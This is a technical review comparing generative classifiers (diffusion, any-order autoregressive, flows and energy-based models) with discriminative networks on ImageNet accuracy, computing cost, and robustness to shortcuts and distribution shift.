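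Changing how the errors at each noise level are weighted can improve a diffusion model's accuracy even after training. Sudakov and colleagues found that a trained model classified 66.3% of ImageNet images correctly with the weights the true ELBO requires, and 75.1% with equal weights. Another set of weights reduced its accuracy to 12.6%, so a capable model can classify very poorly because of the weighting alone.

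These experiments suggest that most of the largest failures came from poor weighting and poor use of the label, both of which can be corrected. The nine points lost by the ImageNet flow are the best evidence that generative modeling conflicts with accurate classification, at least in a network of that size.

### Is a reweighted model still generative?

A flow trained only on the label term still defines a likelihood p(x|y) for every class and classifies by Bayes' rule. But its training does not constrain how probable an image is overall, because scaling the image's likelihood by the same factor for every class leaves its label probabilities unchanged. This training is discriminative by the usual definition, whatever the form of the model.

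Such a model may learn little about images, as its bits per dimension show. A colour value has 256 possible levels, so storing it takes 8 bits without a model. On ImageNet, the flows with β = 4 or more needed over 8 bits per value, so they described photographs worse than a model that treats every possible image as equally likely. The flow trained only on labels needed 47 bits per value.

Generated images are a less reliable test. Ardizzone and colleagues blended pairs of pictures inside the flow and found that the resulting images became less plausible as the label weight increased. But a model can classify well before it generates well. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained a diffusion classifier to recognise blond hair, and it reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, while its pictures still had obvious flaws. Its accuracy and its noise prediction improved together as training continued.

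A more practical test is whether the likelihoods can distinguish ordinary photographs from corrupted ones. Mackowiak and colleagues' flow with β = 2 had an average detection score of 73.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The flow trained only on labels classified more accurately, but its detection score was 44.2, and detecting such images is a main reason for using a generative classifier.

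The flow's 76.3% accuracy on ImageNet is therefore evidence that invertible networks can classify photographs almost as well as ResNet-50, but not that generative training can achieve this accuracy. The flows that still encoded images in fewer bits than raw storage, which uses 8 bits per value, reached 67.3% and 71.7%, between six and ten points below ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the flow with γ = 1 needed only 5.25 bits per value, and its accuracy was within about one point of the same network's when trained discriminatively.

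## ImageNet comparisons of newer generative classifiers, and their computing cost

The flows that still modelled ImageNet pictures reasonably well were six to ten points less accurate than ResNet-50. Since 2023, diffusion and autoregressive models trained without a separate label term have come much closer to the accuracy of discriminative networks. People cannot interpret the parts of these models, so the comparisons test only how much accuracy a model loses by being generative. The most accurate of them need at least a thousand times as much computation per image as a CNN.

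### How a diffusion classifier works

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned existing diffusion models into classifiers without training them any further. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Draw a noise level t between 1 and 1,000 and a random noise pattern ε.
2. Mix the noise into the image x to get x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε. The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 at low noise levels and close to 0 at high ones.
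3. Run the network once for each class c and record the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖², where ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise.

The classifier then picks the class with the lowest average error.

The classifier tests every class with the same noise patterns because the error depends much more on the noise than on the class. Suppose one pattern gives a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog an error of 108 under the correct label and 110 under "Samoyed", a similar breed, while another pattern gives 150 and 152. The correct label's error is lower by 2 both times. But if the classifier used the second pattern for "Great Pyrenees" and the first for "Samoyed", it would compare 150 with 110 and choose the wrong breed. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the errors for a real photograph of a Great Pyrenees varied widely from pattern to pattern, but the difference between the two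 breeds varied much less.

They applied the method to DiT-XL, a diffusion transformer trained only on ImageNet. On 10,000 validation images, it reached 77.5% accuracy at 256 × 256 pixels and 79.1% at 512 × 512. On the same images, the CNN ResNet-101 reached 77.7%. Two vision transformers (ViTs), discriminative networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, reached 80.4% and 81.2%. DiT's developers designed it to generate pictures, and they altered the training images only by flipping some of them horizontally.

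### Averaging over token orders

Most autoregressive image models read an image's tokens in a fixed order, such as row by row. Sudakov and colleagues used RandAR, a model that can read them in any order because a marker before each token gives its position in the image. They classify an image as follows:

1. Compress the image into 256 tokens.
2. Draw K random orders, and use the same orders for every class.
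3. For each class c and each order π, run the network once and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens to get log p(x|π, c).
4. Average these log-likelihoods over the K orders and choose the class with the highest average.

With the true probabilities, the order would make no difference, because p(ear) × p(tail|ear) and p(tail) × p(ear|tail) both equal the probability of an ear and a tail together. If two orders give different likelihoods, at least one of the likelihoods must be wrong. Averaging over orders cancels some of these errors.

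The improvement from averaging is the strongest evidence that immature tooling causes part of the accuracy gap, because the trained network stays the same:

| Number of orders | RandAR-L | RandAR-XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| 5 | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 76.8% | 80.4% |
| 20 | 76.9% | 81.3% |

L and XL stand for large and extra large. Sudakov and colleagues also trained a large model that processes images only row by row, and it reached 70.1%. Learning every order therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about three points before averaging, but averaging more than made up for the loss.

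Some of this gain might not be specific to generative models. Combining several predictions, such as those for several crops of the same picture, often makes discriminative networks more accurate too, though usually by much less than ten points.

In a second experiment, with a smaller RandAR, accuracy sometimes depended heavily on how the likelihood was estimated. The first method predicts the tokens one after another, while the second hides some of them and predicts all the hidden ones from the rest. Sudakov and colleagues prove that both methods give the same score on average over all orders and all choices of hidden tokens. But with a single pass per class, the same network was 58.6% accurate with the first method and 34.8% with the second. With 60 passes, the accuracies were 71.1% and 70.1%.

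Diffusion classifiers have less to gain from further averaging. When Sudakov and colleagues raised the number of noise levels from 100 to 200, DiT-XL's accuracy rose only from 76.5% to 76.8%. Using several noise patterns at each level did not help noticeably. Noisy estimates therefore probably don't explain why DiT is still less accurate than the best discriminative networks.

### Likelihood smoothing

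A better estimate also helped the next-scale model of Chen and colleagues. Tiny changes to an image can drastically change the model's tokens, so they averaged over ten slightly noisy versions of each image, a method called likelihood smoothing. This raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 83.3% to 88.3%, closing more than half of the gap to ResNet-50, which reached 91.9% on the same test.

Accuracy was highest with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and fell to 39.5% with a standard deviation of 1, probably because the noisy versions no longer represented the same picture. Using two noisy versions raised accuracy to 85.3%, and there was no further gain beyond about 16.

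Sudakov and colleagues dealt with the same problem during training. Their compressor reconstructed images almost as well after noise had changed 27% of the tokens, so they added such noise to the training images. This raised the accuracy of RandAR-L with 20 orders from 76.9% to 78.0%.

### Accuracy with matched training data

Sudakov and colleagues compared these classifiers with discriminative networks of similar size. All the models learned from ImageNet's standard training set of about 1.2 million pictures, at the same resolution:

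| Model | Type | L size | XL size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Discriminative | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| ViT | Discriminative | 80.3% | – |
| RandAR, 20 orders | Generative, autoregressive | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| DiT, 250 noise levels | Generative, diffusion | 77.1% | 77.2% |
| Next-scale model, smoothed and fine-tuned | Generative, autoregressive | 71.7% | 71.9% |

DINOv2 learns image features without labels, and a linear classifier then learns to predict the labels from those features. DINOv2 was the most accurate model at both sizes, but RandAR trailed it by 3.9 points at the L size and only 1.4 at the XL size. The smaller gap is consistent with the idea that describing the whole image uses up capacity that a larger network can spare. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and DiT hardly improved with size.

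RandAR-XL also beat every ResNet in the study, including ResNet-152 at 78.3%, although the ResNets are much smaller networks.

The 1.4-point difference between RandAR-XL and DINOv2-XL could be partly chance. Because generative classifiers are slow, Sudakov and colleagues tested on only 2,000 of the 50,000 validation images, so 1.4 points is 28 images. For example, if the two models were equally good and exactly one of them was right on 200 of the images, a difference of 28 or more in either direction would occur about one time in twenty. RandAR-XL's lead over DiT-XL is 82 images, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Sudakov and colleagues report that larger subsets changed the accuracies only slightly.

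### Differences in training recipes

The models were trained on the same images but with different methods. Researchers have spent years finding ways to alter training images to keep discriminative networks from overfitting. One of these, Mixup, blends two images and their labels. If a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, the network learns to give those probabilities.

Mixup, which blends training images from different classes, is harder to apply to a generative classifier, because the classifier has to learn what the pictures in each class look like. A blend of two classes is not a typical picture of either, and training the model to treat it as one could distort the likelihoods for both. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues list Mixup among the methods that typical classifiers use but DiT did not. They expect more advanced changes to the training images to improve DiT's accuracy.

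Sudakov and colleagues found that a simpler change, training DiT on random crops, noticeably improved its classification. Better training methods might therefore further narrow the gap between generative and discriminative classifiers.

But the discriminative networks may not have reached their limits on ImageNet either. In the tests by Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, the base-size ViT was 0.8 points more accurate than the large one with the same patch size. This suggests the training recipe did not make full use of the larger network. RandAR-XL's 81.3% is about the same as the base-size ViT's 81.2%, though the two groups used different test images.

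### Classifiers with more training data

Discriminative networks often learn from more images than any model in this comparison did. The released versions of DINOv2, for example, learned from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, so Sudakov and colleagues trained new versions on the standard training set. The 82.7% in the table may therefore understate how accurate discriminative networks can be with more data.

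Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generative model with far more training data. They gave it the class names as text and did not train it on ImageNet's labels. It reached 61.4% accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images. Of two discriminative models that match images with text, CLIP with a ResNet-50 reached 58.2% and the much larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 reached 76.8%.

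This is not a fair test of generative classification, because the models learned from different images. Stable Diffusion's developers filtered its training images for resolution, attractiveness and safety, and only 3.4% of the ImageNet test images would have passed all three filters.

### Why a lower bound classifies better

Sudakov and colleagues' score is not RandAR's best estimate of the likelihood. If every order is equally likely, the likelihood of an image is the average of p(x|π, c) over all orders, and its logarithm is at least as high as the average of the logarithms:

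log E[p(x|π, c)] ≥ E[log p(x|π, c)]

The classifier uses the right-hand side, which is only a lower bound on the left-hand side. With 20 orders, RandAR-XL was 81.3% accurate using the lower bound and 76.0% accurate using a direct estimate of the left-hand side.

A made-up example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose the network gives a picture of a hen these log-likelihoods under three orders:

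| Class | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average of logarithms | Logarithm of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | −3000 | −3001 | −3002 | −3001.0 | −3000.7 |
| Cock | −2999 | −3008 | −3009 | −3005.3 | −3000.1 |

The average of the logarithms correctly favours "hen". The direct estimate favours "cock", because a log-likelihood of −2999 corresponds to a likelihood thousands of times as large as one of −3008. The direct estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the order with the highest likelihood for each class.

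Sudakov and colleagues suggest that the lower bound works better because RandAR's training maximised it. This would also explain why diffusion classifiers do better with equal weights than with the weights of the true ELBO, since DiT-XL learned to predict noise with equal weights. When Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues replaced the equal weights with the true ELBO weights, DiT-XL's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 71.6%.

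Another likely reason is that 20 orders are far too few for the direct estimate. There are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to order 256 tokens, and a few rare orders with unusually high likelihoods could dominate the true average. If so, the exact likelihood might give an accuracy above 76.0%, but nobody could compute it.

A loose bound can therefore work well for classification if it is loose by about the same amount for every class, so a tighter bound is not always better. This makes it less likely that loose bounds were the main reason VAEs failed on CIFAR-10.

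### The cost of classifying one image

With 1,000 classes and 20 orders, RandAR needs 20,000 passes through the network to classify one image, one for each combination of class and order. With 250 noise levels, DiT needs 250,000.

Chen and colleagues measured both accuracy and computation on 100 ImageNet classes. One GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations:

| Classifier | Accuracy | GFLOPs per image |
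|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 4.1 |
| Diffusion, 25 samples for every class | 86.3% | 286,288 |
| Diffusion, with pruning | 90.3% | 415,056 |
| Next-scale model, every class in full | 83.3% | 14,105 |
| Next-scale model, pruned, smoothed and fine-tuned | 89.3% | 4,649 |

The pruned diffusion classifier did about 100,000 times as much arithmetic as ResNet-50 and was still slightly less accurate. The improved next-scale model did about a ninetieth of the diffusion classifier's arithmetic, but that was still over 1,100 times as much as ResNet-50's.

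The computing time also slows research. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet picture with Stable Diffusion, even with pruning. At that speed, one graphics processor would need 19 months to classify the full validation set. This is why many of the accuracies come from small subsets, which makes small differences between models hard to measure.

### Pruning unlikely classes

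Pruning saves computation by ruling out unlikely classes early. In the pruned diffusion classifier, each of the 100 classes first gets 25 noise samples, and the five best classes then get 225 more each. This takes 3,625 passes, compared with 25,000 if every class got 250 samples.

Chen and colleagues' next-scale model represents an image from coarse to fine, so the first round of classification can use less computation. The six coarsest of its ten token maps contain only 91 of the 680 tokens but cover the whole picture, which is often enough to rule out a tench (a fish) when the picture shows a hen. The classifier scores all 100 classes on these coarse maps, then the best ten on all the tokens, and finally the best three with smoothing. The first round takes roughly 1,900 GFLOPs, and the other two take about 2,700 together.

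Pruning reduces the computation the classifier needs, but the amount still grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the first round would take about 19,000 GFLOPs. If any round removes the correct class, the classifier gets the image wrong, because later rounds cannot restore that class.

A small discriminative network could do the first round instead. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues report that this would make their diffusion classifier faster and more accurate, although it would no longer be purely generative.

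Another option is to reduce the computation in each pass. *BiGain* (2026) combines pruning with a method that compresses the tokens inside a diffusion network. RandAR saves computation mainly by needing fewer passes. With four orders, RandAR-XL was 78.1% accurate, compared with 76.8% for DiT-XL with 200 noise levels. Sudakov and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 25 times over DiT.

A faster image generator can be a less accurate classifier. MeanFlow, a relative of diffusion models, can generate a picture in one or a few steps instead of hundreds. But when Chen and colleagues used it to classify images with 25 samples per class, it was 50.3% accurate, 36 percentage points below DiT with the same number of samples.

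### Flows that need only one pass

Mackowiak and colleagues' flow needs only one pass to evaluate all the classes. In Chen and colleagues' test, it used 9.2 GFLOPs per image, but its accuracy was only 51.1%.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Flowing Backwards*, found a shortcut for classifying images with flows that take the class as an input. Such a flow represents each class by a list of numbers called an embedding. They give the flow the average of all the embeddings and compute the log-likelihood of the image. A backward pass then computes how fast the log-likelihood would rise if the average shifted slightly towards each class's embedding, and the classifier picks the class with the fastest rise. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass for all thousand classes.

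This method classified 40.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly at 64 × 64 pixels, using a flow called TARFlow. The shortcut may account for some of the errors, because it assumes that the likelihood changes at a constant rate all the way to each class. However, Chen, Xu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the flow's internal features, and the best result was about the same, which suggests that the features themselves were poor.

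Training the flow to make its internal features resemble those of a pretrained vision network raised its accuracy to between 47% and 62%, depending on which layers were matched and how. As with the VAEs that used VGG16's features, some of this accuracy comes from the pretrained network. The most accurate version did not generate the best images.

### Joint energy-based models

A joint energy-based model gets a likelihood from an ordinary classifier network. The network computes one score f_y(x) for each class y, and the model defines

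p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images and labels add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z for photographs, but classification doesn't require it. Bayes' rule divides p(x, y) by the sum over all classes, so Z cancels:

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ exp(f_y′(x))

This is how a standard discriminative network turns its scores into probabilities, and it takes only one pass. The same scores also give the image's overall log-probability, log p(x) = log Σ exp(f_y(x)) − log Z. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out that one network therefore provides both the label term and the image term of the training objective.

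The extra computation happens during training. Raising the likelihood of real images also requires lowering it for other images, or the network could just raise all its scores. The model therefore has to generate images as it learns. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), the original 2019 version ran about 20 sampling steps for every update of the network. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training as unstable and its images as poor.

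Yin and colleagues replaced it with adversarial training, which teaches the network to resist images altered to fool it. Sudakov and colleagues tested the resulting model, which uses a large modern CNN, and found it 76.4% accurate on ImageNet, only 1.6 points below RandAR-L. It needs one pass, while RandAR-L needs 20,000.

The result shows that a model can assign relative likelihoods to photographs and still classify them with little computation. It is less useful for measuring how much accuracy a model loses by being generative. The model learns p(y|x) directly as part of its training, so much of its accuracy may come from discriminative learning. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which may explain why the model did worse than the ViT.

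Researchers are still looking for better ways to combine generation and classification. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) trains a single flow to do both, and argues that earlier joint energy-based models generate worse images than dedicated generators.

### Generative training for fast classifiers

*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) changes only the training loss of an ordinary discriminative network. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) equals p(y|x) p(x) / p(y). The network does not model p(x), so p(x) is constant during training and can be dropped. The remaining loss is lower when the network gives an image's correct label a high probability relative to the average probability it gives that label across all images. Classification still takes one pass. But because the network never learns which images are probable, it cannot use an image's likelihood to distinguish ordinary photographs from unfamiliar ones.

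Sudakov and colleagues propose, but have not tested, distillation, in which a fast discriminative network would learn to reproduce the class probabilities of a slow generative classifier. Labelling ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures with 20 orders and no pruning would take 24 billion passes. RandAR-XL processed only about 128 million pictures during its whole training, counting repeats, so preparing the labels could take much more computation than training the model did. Pruning and using fewer orders would reduce the computation, and the labels would have to be prepared only once.

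If the fast network matched RandAR-XL's accuracy, the large amount of computation needed to classify each image would no longer be a reason to avoid generative training. But the fast network would output only class probabilities, so anyone who also wanted likelihoods would still have to run the generative model. Computing the likelihood for a single known class takes 20 passes instead of 20,000.

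## Accuracy on shifted data and on text

The ImageNet accuracies compared so far come from test images collected the same way as the training images. A deployed classifier usually has to classify data that differ from its training data, and this distribution shift may reverse which of two classifiers is more accurate.

### Shortcuts and the choice of test set

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In one example, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

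An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. The Waterbirds benchmark makes this easy to see. Its makers cut out photographs of birds and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of training images of each kind:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
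| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of pictures with this training mix. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the same classifier would be right on half of the test pictures. It would be wrong on every waterbird over land. A classifier that ignored the background and recognised 90% of the birds would score 5 points lower on the training mix and 40 points higher on the even split.

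For this reason, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and misleading feature a classifier handles worst.

### Five benchmarks

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak compared generative and discriminative classifiers on Waterbirds and four other benchmarks:

- CelebA asks whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Only 1,387 of about 163,000 training images show blond men, so being male is a shortcut to "not blond".
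- Camelyon17 asks whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that contributed no training data.
- FMoW asks for the type of building or land use in a satellite image. As *WILDS* (2020) explains, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. The score is the lowest share of correct answers on toxic or on harmless comments that mention one of eight demographic groups.

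For images, Li, Kumar and Pathak compared a generative diffusion model with 395 million parameters to discriminative ResNets of three sizes. For text, they compared a generative autoregressive model to a discriminative transformer encoder, which takes the whole comment as input and outputs class probabilities. They trained all the classifiers from scratch. They chose settings using only validation data that resembled the training data, because in practice nobody knows in advance which shift will occur.

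They also tried discriminative methods designed to resist shortcuts. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a network, finds the training examples it handles badly, and trains a second network that sees those examples more often. Another method shows the network equal numbers of examples from each class. The table gives the best result of any discriminative method in a separate column:

| Benchmark | Ordinary test: discriminative | Ordinary test: generative | Shifted test or worst group: discriminative | Same, best discriminative method | Same, generative |
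|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on every shifted test or worst group, and on three of the five ordinary tests. Its lead varied widely. On CelebA's worst group it scored 69.4% against 68.9%, which is a difference of one photograph if that group was blond men, because the test set contains only 180 of them.

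The lead on Waterbirds is very large, partly because the discriminative networks were weak. They scored 88.8% on the ordinary test, while classifying by background alone would score 95% on the training mix. They had fewer than 5,000 training images and no pretraining, so they may not have learned even this shortcut well. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary discriminative training reached 60% on the minority groups, and a method that used each training image's group label reached 83%. The two studies may not score these groups in the same way, but discriminative networks can clearly do better than 32.2%.

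The diffusion model also had help from pretraining, because it worked on images compressed by a network that had learned from other data. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced that network with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost 29 points above the best discriminative result. On shifted Camelyon17 data, the simple compression raised accuracy to 93.8%, so pretraining can't explain the advantage in general.

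The diffusion model was also far larger than the ResNets, the smallest of which has 26 million parameters. But larger ResNets did no better than smaller ones on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW performance improved only up to the middle size.

### Better classifiers or more robust ones?

A classifier can do better on shifted data because it is better overall. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy on ordinary test data usually predicts accuracy on shifted data closely. If we plot shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy on a suitable scale, the models fall almost on a straight line, whether they are neural networks or older methods such as nearest neighbours. A model above the line has effective robustness, which means it does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

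On Waterbirds and FMoW, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that the generative classifiers were more accurate than the discriminative ones on both the original and the shifted data, but no more robust than their accuracy on the original data would predict. On CelebA, CivilComments, Living-17 and Entity-30, they were more accurate on the shifted data than this would predict, and perhaps also on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the test set contains different subtypes of each class from the training set.

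A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did better on CelebA than one trained from scratch, but it did not reach the generative classifiers' line either.

### Why a shortcut might stop a discriminative model from learning

Li, Kumar and Pathak suggest that once a discriminative model can use a shortcut to answer correctly and confidently, further training teaches it little else. Its loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability it gives the correct label, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p. The gradient's size is 0.5 when the model splits its probability evenly between two labels, one of them correct, but only 0.01 when a shortcut has already raised p to 0.99.

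A generative model cannot finish in this way, because it can always predict the words of a comment a little better.

To test the idea, they measured how much each training example in CivilComments would change the model's parameters (the gradient norm). The minority group consisted of toxic comments that mention Black people. In the discriminative model, the gradient norm soon fell almost to zero for the majority group. It started high for the minority group but eventually decayed too, which is consistent with the model memorising the exceptions. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradient norms throughout, and these rose slightly during training.

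The measurements fit the explanation, but they don't show what the generative model learned from its larger gradients. Much of it could be grammar or spelling, which are unrelated to toxicity.

### The same architecture on toxic comments

The cleanest comparison of the objectives is the one described earlier, which used the same transformer each time. Its data came from CivilComments, and the worst-group accuracies reverse the ranking:

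| The model learns to predict | Ordinary test | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, and then the label from the text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The middle row is evidence against the gradient explanation. That model also had to predict every word, so its learning signal should not have run out, yet it did no better on the worst group than the purely discriminative model. A lasting signal is therefore not enough to produce the advantage, which appeared only when the model classified by comparing the likelihood of the text under each label.

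Part of the reversal could come from the threshold for calling a comment toxic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and a classifier catches 38 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 91.8% overall but only 38% on the toxic comments. With a lower threshold and no retraining, the same classifier might catch 62 toxic comments and wrongly flag 165 harmless ones. Its overall accuracy would fall to 79.7%, but its accuracy on toxic comments, still its worst score, would rise to 62%. These figures are made up but close to the real ones.

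The generative classifier may have had such a lower threshold. Li, Kumar and Pathak describe the text classifier as picking the label that makes the comment most probable, without adjusting for how common each label is. If toxic comments are rare, this favours "toxic" more than Bayes' rule would.

The fairest discriminative model to compare is then the one trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, because it also treats the labels as equally common. With the encoder, it reached 90.1% on the ordinary test and 58.1% on the worst group. The generative classifier scored about 3 points higher on the worst group and about 10 points lower overall. The encoder is a different and larger network, so this comparison is less controlled, but it suggests that the 26-point gain in the table overstates what the generative objective contributes.

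### Text classifiers with different amounts of data

CivilComments is a single dataset with a known shortcut. *Generative or Discriminative?*, the 2025 study of text classification by Kasa and colleagues, covered nine datasets, including film reviews, news articles and tweets, and tested on ordinary data. They trained five kinds of transformer from scratch, each at three sizes, on between 128 examples and the full training set. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 training runs.

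Only one of the five models is strictly a generative classifier: an autoregressive model that is given the label first and then predicts the text. Another autoregressive model is given the text first and then predicts the label. A masked language model and a text diffusion model learn to fill in hidden words, and they classify by filling in a hidden label. The fifth model, an encoder, is purely discriminative.

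The best choice depended on the size of the model as well as the amount of data:

| Layers | Few training examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All close to guessing | Encoder |
| 6 | Text diffusion | Encoder ahead of text diffusion |
| 12 | Label-first autoregressive and text diffusion ahead of encoder | Masked language model |

The 12-layer masked language model was the best method on all nine full datasets. It models the text, as a generative model does, but predicts the probability of the label directly. Of the two autoregressive models, the one that predicts the label last generally did worse than the one that puts it first when examples were scarce, and better when they were plentiful. So with enough data, modelling the text was useful, but classifying through p(x|y) was not the best way to use it.

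Kasa and colleagues also tested the models on damaged texts, and the label-first generative classifier was less robust than the 12-layer encoder. They removed random words until a model's F1 score fell by 10%, which took 51% of the words for the encoder and 38% for the generative classifier. When they replaced words with random ones instead, the figures were 32% for the encoder and 29% for the generative classifier. Text diffusion tolerated the most damage in both tests, probably because it trains on texts with missing words.

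These results are consistent with those on CivilComments, because random damage is a different kind of shift. Ignoring a shortcut does not help when the useful words are missing. A generative classifier also has to assign every nonsense word a probability under each label, and small differences between these probabilities can add up to a wrong answer.

### Sketches, paintings and corrupted photographs

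For ImageNet, researchers have built several shifted test sets. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise or heavy JPEG compression. ImageNet-A collects natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual viewpoints. Sudakov and colleagues tested their any-order autoregressive classifier, RandAR, on all of them:

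| Test set | DINOv2-XL (discriminative) | DiT-XL (diffusion) | RandAR-XL (autoregressive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.7% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 48.6% | 40.2% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4% | 36.7% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet-C, noise | 50.0% | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet-C, JPEG | 75.4% | 66.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 34.5% | 15.3% | 23.3% |
| ObjectNet | 45.5% | 32.1% | 39.7% |

The generative classifier RandAR-XL was slightly less accurate than DINOv2-XL on ordinary photographs but clearly more accurate on renditions, sketches and noisy images. It was therefore more robust to changes in style and to noise. DINOv2-XL was clearly more accurate on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A and the odd viewpoints in ObjectNet.

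RandAR's advantage also depended on model size. At the smaller L size, DINOv2 beat it on ImageNet-R, 47.6% to 46.3%, and an ordinary vision transformer beat it on noisy images, 62.0% to 58.9%. The comparison did not include an XL version of that transformer.

Better likelihood estimates account for much of RandAR's robustness. An earlier version of the L model correctly classified 35.1% of ImageNet-R and 28.9% of ImageNet-Sketch using a single random order. Averaging over 20 orders raised these figures to 46.9% and 40.9% without retraining.

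### A generative advantage or an effect of noise?

Chen and colleagues found no general gain in robustness for next-scale autoregressive classifiers. They tested on about 100 classes from each shifted dataset, with ten images per class:

| Classifier | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 45.5% | 34.7% | 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.5% | 52.0% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
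| Diffusion, with pruning | 38.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Next-scale model, improved | 33.1% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |

The next-scale model beat the ResNet only on ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 does exceptionally badly. The diffusion classifier did well on sketches, but it beat ViT-B/16 by only 17 images out of 1,000, which could be chance.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the robustness comes from training on noisy images rather than from the generative objective itself, because the diffusion model did well on sketches and the next-scale model did not. RandAR is evidence that noisy training isn't the whole explanation. Its L version was trained without added noise and scored 40.9% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 36.1% for a diffusion model of the same size.

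Training that strengthens the class signal can reduce robustness. With smoothed likelihoods, the next-scale model reached 40.4% accuracy on sketches. Adding contrastive fine-tuning lowered this to 36.0%, although the same fine-tuning had improved the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2024) compared people with three text-to-image models used as classifiers. The test pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When their choice matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the diffusion model Imagen and 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training the ResNet on noisy images raised its figure to 57%, so noise seems to explain part of the effect. But Parti, an autoregressive model, reached 92% without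 diffusion training.

Imagen's mistakes also resembled people's more than any earlier model's did. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement about which images are hard and 1 means perfect agreement, Imagen scored 0.31 and the best discriminative model, the very large ViT-22B, scored 0.26. But ViT-22B was more accurate on the 17 sets of distorted images, at 80% against Imagen's 71%. The models had learned from huge and different collections of images, so the comparison is weak evidence about what the generative objective contributes.

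### Repeating the benchmarks

Sudakov and colleagues repeated three of the five benchmarks with different networks. On CelebA, the generative classifiers were again more accurate on the worst group. RandAR-L reached 63.9%, while a vision transformer of the same size reached 35.9% with ordinary training and 45.3% when the classes were balanced. On FMoW, the generative classifiers reached about 27% in the worst region, and the vision transformers reached about 14%.

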